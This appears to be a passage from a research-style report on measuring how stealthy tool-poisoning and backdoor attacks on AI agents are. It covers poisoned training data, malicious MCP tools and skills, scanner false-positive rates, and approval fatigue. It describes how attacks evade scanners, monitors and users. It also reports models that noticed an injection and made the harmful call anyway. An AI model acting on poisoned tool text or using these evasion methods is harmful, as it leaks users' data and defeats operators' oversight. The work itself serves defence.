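The experiments in *Malice in Agentland* show how many questions a success rate and a task score can leave unanswered. Boisvert and colleagues put backdoors into small open models and tested the models on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent works in customer service and uses tools to look up and change orders. The researchers ran each of the 115 test tasks in the benchmark's retail section three times. In WebArena, the agent completes tasks in a web browser, and they ran 165 of these tasks twice each. The main targeted behaviour was a call that sent the user's information to the attacker's server.

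Two of the attacker's routes involve only supplying training data or models. The attacker may add poisoned examples to the data a developer uses to fine-tune (further train) an agent, or publish a backdoored model that a developer then fine-tunes on clean data.

The remaining route can involve a poisoned tool. Developers often have a stronger "teacher" agent carry out tasks and then train a cheaper "student" model on the record. On τ-Bench, the attacker controlled one of the teacher's tools and added hostile text to that tool's output. The teacher obeyed the text, and the student learned from the teacher's example. Because the lasting damage came through training, removing the tool afterwards would not repair the student. On WebArena, the hostile text was in web pages instead of a tool.

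| Source of the backdoor | Benchmark and model | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, 5% poisoned | τ-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| Training data, 25% poisoned | WebArena, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.0% | 100% |
| Tool output seen by the teacher | τ-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.8% | 100% |
| Web pages seen by the teacher | WebArena, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 91.7% |

When the attacker supplied a backdoored model, attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena after further training on thousands of clean examples.

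The researchers conclude that a backdoored agent can look like an improvement, but how far this holds depends on the baseline. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B completed 22.6% of the τ-Bench retail tasks, so both poisoned versions in the table look much better. But a developer who fine-tuned it on clean data would have got 41.7%, which is 6.3 points higher than the version with 5% poisoned training data.

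That fall may be due to chance. The published margins of error match a calculation that treats each model's 345 runs as independent. Under that assumption, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 14 points to a rise of about 1. The data are consistent with an attack that has no effect on the agent's work or one that noticeably harms it.

The very high attack success rates are convincing evidence that the backdoors worked. The results tables contain much less evidence for the second half of the two-mode definition, that the backdoors stayed inactive without the trigger. An appendix mentions two versions of the attack success rate, marked plus and minus, which presumably stand for trials with and without the trigger, but the tables give only one. High task success does not show that the backdoors stayed inactive, because an agent could send every customer's details to the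 attacker and still complete every order.

Measuring task success is a reasonable way to detect attacks that disrupt the agent's task, but it is a poor way to detect theft. When the researchers changed the targeted behaviour on WebArena so that the agent went to a website chosen by the attacker, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and task success dropped to 5%.

The study includes a useful control for the teacher route. The researchers used the same hostile text in data collection and in the final test, so the result could have been ordinary prompt injection. To check, they gave the text to student models without the poisoned training, and the attack succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. With the training, it succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and 92% on WebArena. The training accounts for the difference, although the WebArena model was already quite vulnerable.

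Most of the defences did badly. None of the four safety models that screened the training data found more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples. One of them found 69% of the examples from poisoned web pages, with no false alarms, but under 10% of those from the poisoned tool. Two safety programs that monitored the agents at work did little to stop attacks by the teacher route, which still succeeded 100% of the time on τ-Bench and at least 85% of the time on WebArena.

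The researchers also tried a method that looks for signs of a backdoor in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Its detection rate was 100% on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. An operator would therefore have learned almost nothing from its alarms.

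## Measuring stealth before a tool is used

The weight-inspection method that Boisvert and colleagues tried caught every backdoored agent but was nearly useless, because it also flagged almost every harmless task. Checks on tools can fail in the same way. Before a tool is used, the observers that might detect the poisoning are the registry's scanner and the installer. An attack's stealth against either of them is the share of poisoned tools that get through, which is one minus the detection rate. A tester has to report this with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless tools that the same check flags, because a check could get a perfect detection rate by rejecting every tool or avoid all false alarms by approving every tool.

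### Running a check on both kinds of tool

The tester chooses a set of poisoned and harmless tools, which is most of the work, then locks the check's settings, runs the check on every tool and counts the flags in each group.

The poisoned samples used to test a scanner have to work, because a scanner that misses a description no model obeys has missed very little. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran each malicious skill they generated for *MalSkillBench* in an isolated environment with a real coding agent. They kept 3,214 of 3,757 candidates, including 94.5% of those with harmful code and 75.8% of those that relied on harmful instructions. Their rule was generous to instruction attacks because it also kept those the agent recognised and refused.

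For harmless examples, the same researchers took the 4,000 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub, a public skill registry. False alarms on popular skills affect the most people, and attackers often impersonate these skills. But the skills had already passed the registry's screening, so any scanner used in that screening would seem to raise fewer false alarms than it really does.

Collections also overlap. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined public collections containing 8,414 malicious records, of which 7,539 were distinct. Thirty-four texts were labelled malicious in one collection and harmless in another.

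Many scanners return a list of alerts instead of a verdict, so the tester must use tools that are not in the test to decide how many alerts count as a flag. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) did this for three scanners. One of them, OSS-Detect-Backdoor, raised an average of 11.7 alerts on harmless skills and 6.3 on malicious ones.

### What each kind of check inspects

| Check | What it inspects | What it tends to miss | Harmless tools it tends to flag |
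|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Text and code, for fixed words, characters or commands | Harm expressed in a way its rules do not cover | Tools that use the same words for good reasons |
| Model-based review | The meaning of a description or set of instructions, sometimes with the code | Harm in files the model does not receive | Tools with broad but legitimate powers |
| Code analysis | Scripts and packages, for known malware or risky operations | Harmful instructions in ordinary language | Tools that need to run programs or use the network |
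| Human reading | Whatever the person opens | Whatever the person skips or does not understand | Unfamiliar but honest tools |

These checks seldom flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. One applies fixed rules to text and code. Another, VirusTotal, collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, assesses a skill's instructions and the permissions it requests, partly with a language model. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

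The scanners' results differ according to what each one inspects. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the 25,504 skills that the registry judged merely suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 19,209. Staff of the registry and of NVIDIA wrote the paper, and the registry's verdicts came from a language model that received the scanners' results. The figures therefore show how much the scanners differ, but not which was right. For the same reason, *Context Matters* (2026), which compares scanner reports across skill marketplaces, treats the reports as alerts and not as labels.

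Some false alarms come from behaviour that looks the same in honest and dishonest tools. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers in which a scanner reported critical findings for 11 skills. Eight of the 11 declare that they use a credential. Such a skill typically reads its own key for an online service and then contacts that service, which a simple rule flags as theft. This assessment comes from the library's own maintainers, although they also report that a similar rule found one genuine problem, which they fixed.

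### When the harm is in the script

A reviewer who reads only a skill's instructions can approve a skill whose script is harmful. *SkillScreen* (2026) presents a model-based check with this limit. The check scores the instructions and sends high-scoring skills to a person, but leaves harm that exists only in bundled code to other kinds of analysis.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured how much it matters whether the harmful part of a poisoned skill is in its instructions or in a script. They tested OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that runs on its owner's computer with full access, and connected it to live email and to a payment service in test mode. Twelve of the poisoned skills had harmful text in the instructions, and 14 had a harmful script. They ran each skill five times on each of four models.

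| Model | Attack success, harm in the instructions | Attack success, harm in the script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all the harmful instructions but none of the harmful scripts. In one case, a skill for looking up an internet address had clean instructions and gave the user the right answer, while its script deleted the agent's files in the background.

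The researchers did not count how often the models inspected scripts. They write that most models ran scripts without examining them, and that GPT-5.4 "occasionally" read and refused suspicious ones. Script attacks on GPT-5.4 failed in 16 of 70 runs, but this is not an inspection rate, because a model can read a script and miss the harm, and the study also counted an attack as failed if the agent merely asked for confirmation.

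Giving the model better instructions helped much less against poisoned skills than against other attacks. With Sonnet 4.5, a safety checklist loaded at the start of each session cut the success rate of attacks through the agent's stored memory from 89.2% to 17.5%. For attacks through skills, the rate fell only from 88.5% to 63.8%.

Someone installing a skill can read its script, but they can't read code that runs on a supplier's server. The invoice tool would therefore pass all four kinds of check, even if each worked perfectly.

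### The cross-framework study's scanner

Shaikh and Montaruli measured attacks on running agents in their larger experiment, but they also tested a simple scanner on tool descriptions. The scanner looks for phrases typical of instructions to a model, for encoded text and for descriptions longer than 500 characters. They ran it on 45 attack scenarios, which contained 95 descriptions, and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers. They counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

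| Check | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 6 of 125 (4.8%) |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 (0%) | 1 of 125 (0.8%) |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 3 of 125 (2.4%) |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The second and third checks added three false alarms and no detections. On this sample, the scanner would have done better without them.

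Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool on the same server, for example to tell the model which of two file-reading tools to use. This is good documentation, but an attack through another tool, like the one on Invariant Labs' email tool, also has to mention that tool. In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the harmful text was outside the description, which was the only part the scanner checked. In the rest, the patterns did not cover the way the harmful text was worded.

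The sample of harmless descriptions is small, so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from about 4% to 13%. The true uncertainty is greater still because descriptions from the same server resemble each other. The rate is also per description, while operators usually install whole servers. If flags were independent, a harmless server with 20 tools would have a 78% chance of getting at least one. Flags probably cluster on certain servers, so the real figure is likely lower, but many harmless servers would still be flagged.

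### How many alarms are real

If a registry held 100,000 tools, 100 of them poisoned, a scanner with the 7.2% false-positive rate measured in the test would wrongly flag about 7,200 harmless tools.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 7,200 | about 92,700 | 99,900 |

About 0.6% of the alarms are real, or one in 163. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alarm, finding the 44 poisoned tools would take about 1,200 hours, and 56 others would remain in the registry. Passing the scan is also weak evidence that a tool is safe, because it lowers the chance that the tool is poisoned only from 0.1% to 0.06%.

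In general, if p is the share of tools that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

Share of alarms that are real = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

When poisoned tools are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. Even if the scanner in this example caught every poisoned tool, only 1.4% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at the present detection rate, it could flag no more than about one harmless tool in 2,250.

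This problem does not show up in a test with equal numbers of poisoned and harmless tools, where 86% of the same scanner's alarms would be real. An operator may also have reasons for suspicion that a registry does not, such as when an unknown supplier's tool closely copies a popular one. If one in 20 such tools were poisoned, about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

The assumption of one poisoned tool in 1,000 is reasonable. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports narrowing 98,380 skills to 4,287 and confirming 157 as malicious, which is 0.16% of the total and under 4% of the shortlist. Scanners can be more precise. *MalSkills* (2026) reports that manual review confirmed 400 of the 620 skills its detector flagged in public registries, or about 65%. That share was lower than on the paper's own balanced benchmark, and it does not show how many malicious skills the detector missed.

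### Independent tests of skill scanners

The results below come from two of several evaluations published in 2026 by researchers who did not make the scanners. Wang, Liu and colleagues used 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from collections they had kept out of training. *The Devil Wears Markdown* used 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Test | Scanner | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
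|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Classifier trained on the words in skills | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Cisco Skill Scanner, serious findings only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | SkillSpector, language model switched off | 0% | 0.6% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco Skill Scanner, default | 91% | 55% |
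| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 85% | 67% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | YARA, a pattern-matching program | 91% | 82% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 28% |

No scanner in either test combined a high detection rate with a low false-positive rate. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner did not help.

Cisco's scanner had a detection rate of 2.5% in one test and 91% in the other, but the tests used different skills and settings. Wang, Liu and colleagues gave every scanner only each skill's main instruction file and counted only Cisco's serious findings, while the other test used an alert threshold chosen on separate development data. Neither figure is the product's detection rate in general, so a claim about a scanner needs to state its version, its settings, the files it received and the rule for counting a flag.

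SkillFortify's results show how much the harmless sample matters. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that, in a test by SkillFortify's maker, the tool detected 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. The paper warns that its harmless skills were artificial, and that real ones, which often run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. In the independent test, at the same severity threshold, SkillFortify flagged half of the harmless skills and a quarter of the malicious ones, so a flagged skill was less likely to be malicious than an unflagged one.

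The trained classifier's false-positive rate was 9.4% when its test skills came from the same collections as its training data, but 62.4% when they came from new collections. It had apparently learned what skills from the training collections look like, and treated unfamiliar ones as malicious.

Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. The strongest detected 98.4% of attacks in code but did far worse on attacks in instructions. They also tried general tools for detecting malicious packages or prompt injection, and one of these flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

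### Why test scenarios are not a sample of attacks

A detection rate of 44% does not mean that the scanner would catch 44% of real poisoned tools, because Shaikh and Montaruli chose the mix of scenarios it was tested on. They built the 45 scenarios from published techniques and some new ones of their own. They aimed 26 at the description field, partly because every framework they tested exposes it, and included at least one scenario for every other class they tested. This is a sensible way to cover many techniques, but the same scanner would have scored lower if more scenarios had put the harm in a tool's output.

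Researchers have few real cases to use instead. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six suspicious descriptions in one registry, four of which were demonstrations. Malicious skills are easier to find, but Guo and colleagues traced 81% of their 703 real examples to two accounts. When they scored scanners on these examples alone, VirusTotal's detection rate shifted by 66 percentage points and it rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. The stealthiest attacks are also the least likely to appear among real examples, because researchers can collect only attacks that someone has noticed.

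Attackers also adapt, so detection rates on fixed samples overstate protection. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) found in *Spoofing the Toolbox* that detectors seldom flagged tool descriptions tuned to avoid detection, and that people could not tell these descriptions from harmless ones.

### What people notice

No study appears to have measured how often the people who approve tools at work notice a poisoned description. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), in which 20 participants, mostly developers, researchers and students, used a mock marketplace of 13 MCP servers. Four of the servers were malicious, each with a different kind of attack, and only one represented tool poisoning.

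The participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without any warning. They picked about three each, and 15 of the 20 (75%) picked at least one malicious server. Someone choosing three of the 13 servers at random would pick at least one malicious server 71% of the time, which suggests that the participants' ordinary judgement gave them no protection.

The researchers then revealed that four servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. Together they made 23 of a possible 80 correct identifications, or 29%, while naming four servers at random would yield 31% on average. The comparison is rough because participants may have named fewer than four servers, and the results include only correct identifications, not false positives.

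The six participants who worked in security found an average of 2.2 malicious servers, and the other 14 found an average of 0.7. This suggests that experience helped, but the groups are too small to be sure. Most participants relied on reading source code, which an operator often cannot do for a remote server.

At least 14 participants said a professional appearance, such as star ratings or verified badges, could make them trust a server more. The same researchers submitted a server to three real marketplaces with documentation stating that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three listed it, and one labelled it "safe to use". The server's code did nothing harmful, so a code scanner had nothing to find, but anyone who read the documentation would have known about the simulation.

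Huang and colleagues assumed that people who face frequent approval requests stop reading them, and the interviews support this. Nine of the 20 participants admitted to neglecting warnings and permission requests after the first few uses. One of them, the developer who had found all four malicious servers, described checking the first couple of times and then approving everything by default.

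## Measuring stealth while the agent works

An attacker still needs stealth after an operator approves a poisoned tool, because the tool does its harm while the agent is working for someone. The agent's own model, the user and any monitor that checks the agent's actions could each detect the attack. A tester can measure stealth against any of these observers as the share of successful attacks that the observer fails to detect. Failed attacks matter too, because some reveal the poisoned tool.

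### What there is to notice

An attack can leave several signs during a run, but each of them also appears in runs where nothing is wrong.

| Sign | Who may see it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The task fails | User | Agents often fail at difficult tasks |
| The answer is odd | A user who knows roughly what to expect | The model made a mistake |
| The agent makes an extra call | Monitor, or a user who opens the details | The agent was checking its work |
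| The agent asks for approval | User | Most requests are routine |
| The agent refuses or gives a warning | User, or anyone who reads the logs | The model was overcautious |

In a matched trial, the runs with a legitimate tool show how often each sign of poisoning appears without an attack. If the agent makes an unexplained extra call in one of every ten clean runs, a single extra call is weak evidence of poisoning.

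The product also affects what a user can see. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), a comparison of seven MCP clients, describes Claude Desktop's guardrails as strong and Cursor as highly susceptible to hidden parameters and to attacks through another tool. The same attack could be obvious in one client and invisible in another, so researchers should name the client when they report a stealth result.

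### Four outcomes of a trial

If the attack works by giving the model instructions, a tester can score each trial on whether the targeted behaviour occurred and whether the agent mentioned the hostile text.

| | Agent says nothing about it | Agent remarks on it |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted behaviour occurs | Complied silently | Complied while remarking on it |
| Targeted behaviour does not occur | Ignored silently | Refused aloud |

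An attack success rate combines the two outcomes in the top row and doesn't distinguish between the two in the bottom row, a difference that matters a lot to the operator. When an agent refuses openly, it tells someone that a tool contains a suspicious instruction, so the operator can remove the tool, warn its other users and search old logs for earlier harm. Silently ignoring the instruction protects only the current task. The tool stays connected, and the attack may succeed on the next task or after the operator changes the model.

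An agent that carries out an attack but remarks on it fails to protect the user, though it also exposes the attack. A user who reads the remark can change a stolen password, and a monitor that reads it in time might stop the tool call.

The tester should record whether each remark appears in the final answer, in text between calls or in a reasoning trace that the product hides from users. If the agent runs unattended, even a clear refusal may go unread. The scorer should also be blind to which tool each trial used, as far as the transcript allows.

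These outcomes fit the invoice tool poorly. It gives the model no instruction to refuse, so nearly every success would be silent.

### Twelve frameworks and 18 models

The cross-framework study by Shaikh and Montaruli has the most detailed results on current models. On 22–24 July 2026, they tested all 9,720 combinations of 12 frameworks (counting OpenAI's plain programming interface as one), 18 models and 45 attack scenarios. In each trial, the agent was connected to a malicious server and to a legitimate one with five tools for handling files and web requests, and it received one ordinary request from the user.

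The researchers planted a secret in the agent's folder and monitored a web address that stood in for the attacker's. Both were canaries, meaning bait whose use shows that data has been taken. One automatic check searched the agent's tool calls for the secret, the address, or any attempt to read the planted file. A second searched the server log at the monitored address. An attack counted as successful if either check found evidence. Calls that the model wrote but the framework never sent were excluded.

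Some trials ended in errors, and some models could not run on some frameworks. Of the 9,215 trials with a verdict, the attack succeeded in 2,113, or 22.9%. The evidence for these successes varies in strength.

| Strongest evidence in the trial | Trials | Share of successes | Share of all trials with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a suspect call | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| A request reached the monitored address without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
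| The secret reached the monitored address | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Confirmed data theft therefore occurred in 2.8% of trials, about an eighth of the headline rate. But the lower figure probably understates the danger. In 1,067 of the 1,371 trials in the first row, the agent called one of the malicious server's tools. In this experiment the tool only recorded the call, but a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 trials, the agent read the planted file but did not send it. Anyone quoting the study should say which kind of evidence a figure includes.

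The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand and ran the whole experiment twice. The overall success rate changed by 0.1 percentage points between runs, but about one combination in 15 got a different verdict the second time. The overall rate is therefore much more reliable than the result for any single combination.

The choice of model made the largest difference. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of trials with Claude Fable 5, 12.4% with GPT-5.5 and 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. The scenarios came largely from published techniques, so some models may have been trained on similar attacks and might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

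Fable 5's figure excludes 68 trials in which its provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. In those trials, an operator would have seen an error or an empty reply, which shows that something went wrong but not which tool caused it.

### Refusals, remarks and silence

Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had 530 trials with a verdict. Shaikh and Montaruli report how often each model explicitly refused, which makes it possible to estimate how often an attack failed without a refusal. The last row of this table assumes that all of Opus 4.8's refusals came in trials where the attack failed.

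| Outcome | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 8 (1.5%) | 77 (14.5%) |
| Explicit refusal | 223 (42.1%) | 17 (3.2%) |
| Attack failed without an explicit refusal | 299 (56.4%) | 436 (82.3%) |

The last row includes some trials in which the software rejected the malicious tool before the model ran, so not all of it is silent disregard by the model.

Suppose an operator removes a poisoned tool after the first refusal, and each new task has the same chances as a trial in this table. The probability that the attack succeeds before the agent first refuses is:

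Successes ÷ (successes + explicit refusals)

For Opus 4.8 this is 8 ÷ 231, or about 3%. For Sonnet 4.5 it is 77 ÷ 94, or about 82%. If a model never refused aloud, the attack would almost certainly succeed eventually, however low its success rate per task. The calculation assumes that tasks are independent, but a model tends to respond to the same description in much the same way each time. It also assumes that somebody reads the refusal. Even so, it shows that how often a model refuses aloud can matter as much to an operator as how often the attack succeeds.

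Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in only ten of 527 trials, but in four of those ten the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway. A program that counted any mention of "prompt injection" as a successful defence would have scored these four trials wrongly. The count is too small to estimate how often this happens. Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were among the most susceptible models, complied without any sign of recognising the attack.

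Instructions written in hidden characters, which a person reading the description cannot see, succeeded in none of 209 trials, so hiding them from people did not help the attacker. But the trials evidently all came from a single scenario, since one scenario run on 12 frameworks and 18 models gives 216 combinations. They show that one hidden instruction failed on a wide range of agents, but are weak evidence about other hidden instructions.

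The study did not measure how often the agents completed the user's task, with or without the poisoned tools. It therefore cannot show how often the user's task also failed when an attack succeeded.

### What the frameworks contributed

Nine of the 12 frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli traced the three exceptions to design choices made for other reasons.

Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it refuses to register two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 scenarios reused a legitimate tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6%, mainly because it seldom carried out the call that would have sent the data. The model still requested that call, so a different way of running tools might have allowed it. The rate for smolagents was higher, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as code, which the researchers think makes hostile text more effective.

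The other nine frameworks agree closely partly because their results are averaged across models. For Llama 4 Maverick, the highest and lowest success rates among the nine differed by 36.5 percentage points. Because the framework may make a large difference for a particular model, an operator should test the two together.

The researchers found no deliberate defence in the frameworks' code. It did not search tool descriptions for instruction-like text, limit their length or compare a tool's current description with its earlier one. Some features could give a false impression of protection. Agno can ask a person to confirm a call, but does not examine the description that prompted it. The sandbox in smolagents limits what running code can damage, but the model still receives the hostile text. Pydantic AI checks that a tool's parameters have the right format, but a tool with a malicious description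 can still pass.

The researchers sent five reports of these problems to four organisations, which rejected all of them. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is meant to pass on the server's information unchanged. Microsoft, which makes AutoGen, and deepset, which makes Haystack, both treated a connected server as one the operator had chosen to trust. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the protection against rug pulls was "host-side review of tool calls". Each reply is defensible for the software it concerns, but together they leave the checking to the model provider, the application's developer and whoever approves the calls.

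### MCPTox and intended calls

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, reported much higher success rates. It tested 1,312 attacks, built around 45 real MCP servers, on 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average and most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. The conference version of March 2026 has 1,348 attacks and the same main results.

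The researchers placed a poisoned description among a server's legitimate tools, gave the model a request and recorded which call it chose. They used four labels, which differ from the four outcomes above:

- Success: the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action
- Ignored: the model followed only the user's request
- Direct execution: the model chose the poisoned tool itself
- Refused: the model identified the instruction as suspicious and declined

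"Direct execution" made up 18.9% of the failures. The researchers call it highly risky, but they counted it as a failure because calling an unfamiliar tool is less stealthy than misusing a trusted one. Their definition of success therefore includes stealth.

The most successful type of attack changed a detail in a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email. It succeeded 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 36.7% and 26.7% for the two types that made the agent call a tool for an unrelated purpose. This type also leaves fewer signs, since a monitor that checks only which tools the agent calls would find the expected one.

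The worst models' rates of 72.8% in 2025 and 49.7% in 2026 aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't show that these models became safer. *MCPTox* scores calls that a model intends to make, so it can count a call that would have failed because of a missing file or a blocked connection. The newer study counts only calls the agent actually made. But about half of its successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools, many of which *MCPTox* would probably have counted as failures.

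Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9% of the time in *MCPTox* and 3.6% of the time in the July 2026 experiment. The two tests used different attacks and may have used different versions of the model. Another possible reason for the gap is that in 2026 the model often chose harmful calls but seldom completed any calls through the frameworks. Without a measure of ordinary task success, nobody can tell whether the low 2026 rate reflects caution or trouble using tools.

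The refusal rates have the same problem, but the gap between under 3% for every model in 2025 and 42% for Opus 4.8 suggests that some newer models are much more likely to expose an attack. Sonnet 4.5's rate was only 3.2% in the newer study, which suggests that the change of test does not explain the whole difference.

### Scoring the user's task as well

An attack is easier to notice when it leaves the user's task unfinished. Two benchmarks score both the user's task and the attack. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks that used real MCP servers, with one attack added to each task. One program checked whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, and another checked whether it had achieved the attacker's.

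In one example, a user asks about holdings of Johnson & Johnson shares, but tampered tool metadata changes the company to Tesla. The attack succeeds and the task fails. The user will probably notice if the answer names Tesla, but may not if it gives only a number.

Attack success ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini, and task success ranged from 9.0% for GPT-4o to 21.2% for o4-mini. About a quarter of the attacks came through the user or the host application instead of the server, so these figures don't measure tool poisoning alone. Among the tool-poisoning attacks, those that redirected a call to another tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the other kinds averaged 19.1%.

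The main results give the rates of attack success and task completion separately, but not how often both happened in the same trial. For o4-mini, the rates correspond to 118 successful attacks and 52 completed tasks. Even if every completed task also had a successful attack, at least 66 of the 118 successful attacks happened in trials where the task failed. By the same calculation, at least half of the successful attacks on each of the 13 models happened in trials where the user's task was left unfinished.

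Users would not necessarily have noticed half of the attacks, because the tasks were hard and a user whose agent usually fails has little reason to suspect an attack when it fails again. The benchmark also classes 53.5% of its attacks as "stealth" attacks, meaning that the attacker aims not to alert the user. The researchers did not test whether users would notice these attacks.

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 attack trials on each of ten models. They judged an attack by its effects, such as whether a file had changed. The user's task passed if the agent called the necessary tools, even if its final answer was wrong.

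They then combined the two rates into one score:

Net resilient performance = task success × (1 − attack success)

On average, attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time, agents completed 56.50% of their tasks under attack, and the combined score was 33.70%. GPT-5 had the best combined score, 52.99%, because it completed 84.33% of its tasks. Attacks on it still succeeded 37.17% of the time, more often than on four of the weaker models.

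The task success average excludes four of the 12 attack types because the malicious tool in those attacks returned only hostile text and could not do its advertised job. The attack success average includes them. An operator would be more likely to notice these four types because the tool never works.

In the attack that the researchers single out as stealthy, the malicious tool has an extra parameter for the name of the model the agent is running on, which the tool does not need. An agent that fills in the parameter reveals the name and can still finish the user's task. Attack success averaged 76.50% and task success averaged 75.75%. The leaked information is minor, but an attacker could use the same method to request something more valuable.

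The combined score for this attack is 17.80%, which looks like the share of trials in which the agent completed the task and leaked nothing. That interpretation is right only if the two results are independent, and here they almost certainly are not, because the same call does the user's work and leaks the name. For eight of the ten models the two rates are identical. If they come from the same trials, those models never completed the task without leaking. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing a count for each combination:

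| | Task completed | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | Harm with little outward sign | Harm, with a failure that might prompt questions |
| Attack failed | Safe and useful | Safe, but the attack or the agent's caution may have cost the user the task |

Recording whether the agent remarked on the attack would split each of these four counts in two. The number of top-left cases in which the agent made no remark matters most for stealth against the user.

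### Whether people read approval requests

None of these four experiments had a user or operator watching the agent, so their attack success rates do not show whether a person would notice the attack. This gap matters most for approval requests, which give a person the chance to stop a call before it causes harm.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why an automatic check has replaced the requests as the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and reports that users approve 97% of requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber had reported an earlier company figure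 of 93%.

Neither figure measures how often people approve requests without reading them. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and someone who read each one carefully might also approve 97% of them. To measure attention, a study would have to include requests that a careful reader should reject.

In an Anthropic test of this kind, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The company's automatic classifier, which inspects the agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). mejba.me's *Claude Code Auto Mode* gives 1,053 as the number of paid testers, which fits if each tester saw one dangerous command.

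This is much better evidence than an approval rate, but Anthropic makes the classifier that did well in the comparison, and paid testers may care less about what a command does than people protecting their own files. Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could differences between the people or commands in short and long sessions, unless the company assigned the timing at random.

The test also concerned dangerous commands, not poisoned tools. A person reading a destructive command has at least some chance of recognising it. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, the approval dialog left out the stolen key, so even a careful reader could not have seen it there. To detect the invoice tool's attack, a reader would have to check the account number against another record.

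A direct test would give operators their normal work and mix a few poisoned calls into several hundred harmless ones. The tester would count the poisoned calls that operators approved and the harmless calls they rejected, and record how many requests each operator had already answered at that point. To separate the effect of inattention from that of a badly designed dialog, the tester could show half the operators the full call and the other half the product's usual summary.

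## What selectivity gains and costs an attacker

A selective attack is harder to notice mainly because it does nothing malicious on most tasks. Even a user who reads every approval request carefully can't notice it until it acts. The benefit to the attacker depends on how often the trigger condition occurs, how noticeable each malicious act is, and whether anyone inspects the tool in the meantime.

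### How often ordinary tests miss the condition

Let p be the share of ordinary tasks that meet the trigger condition. A randomly chosen task misses the condition with probability 1 − p, so:

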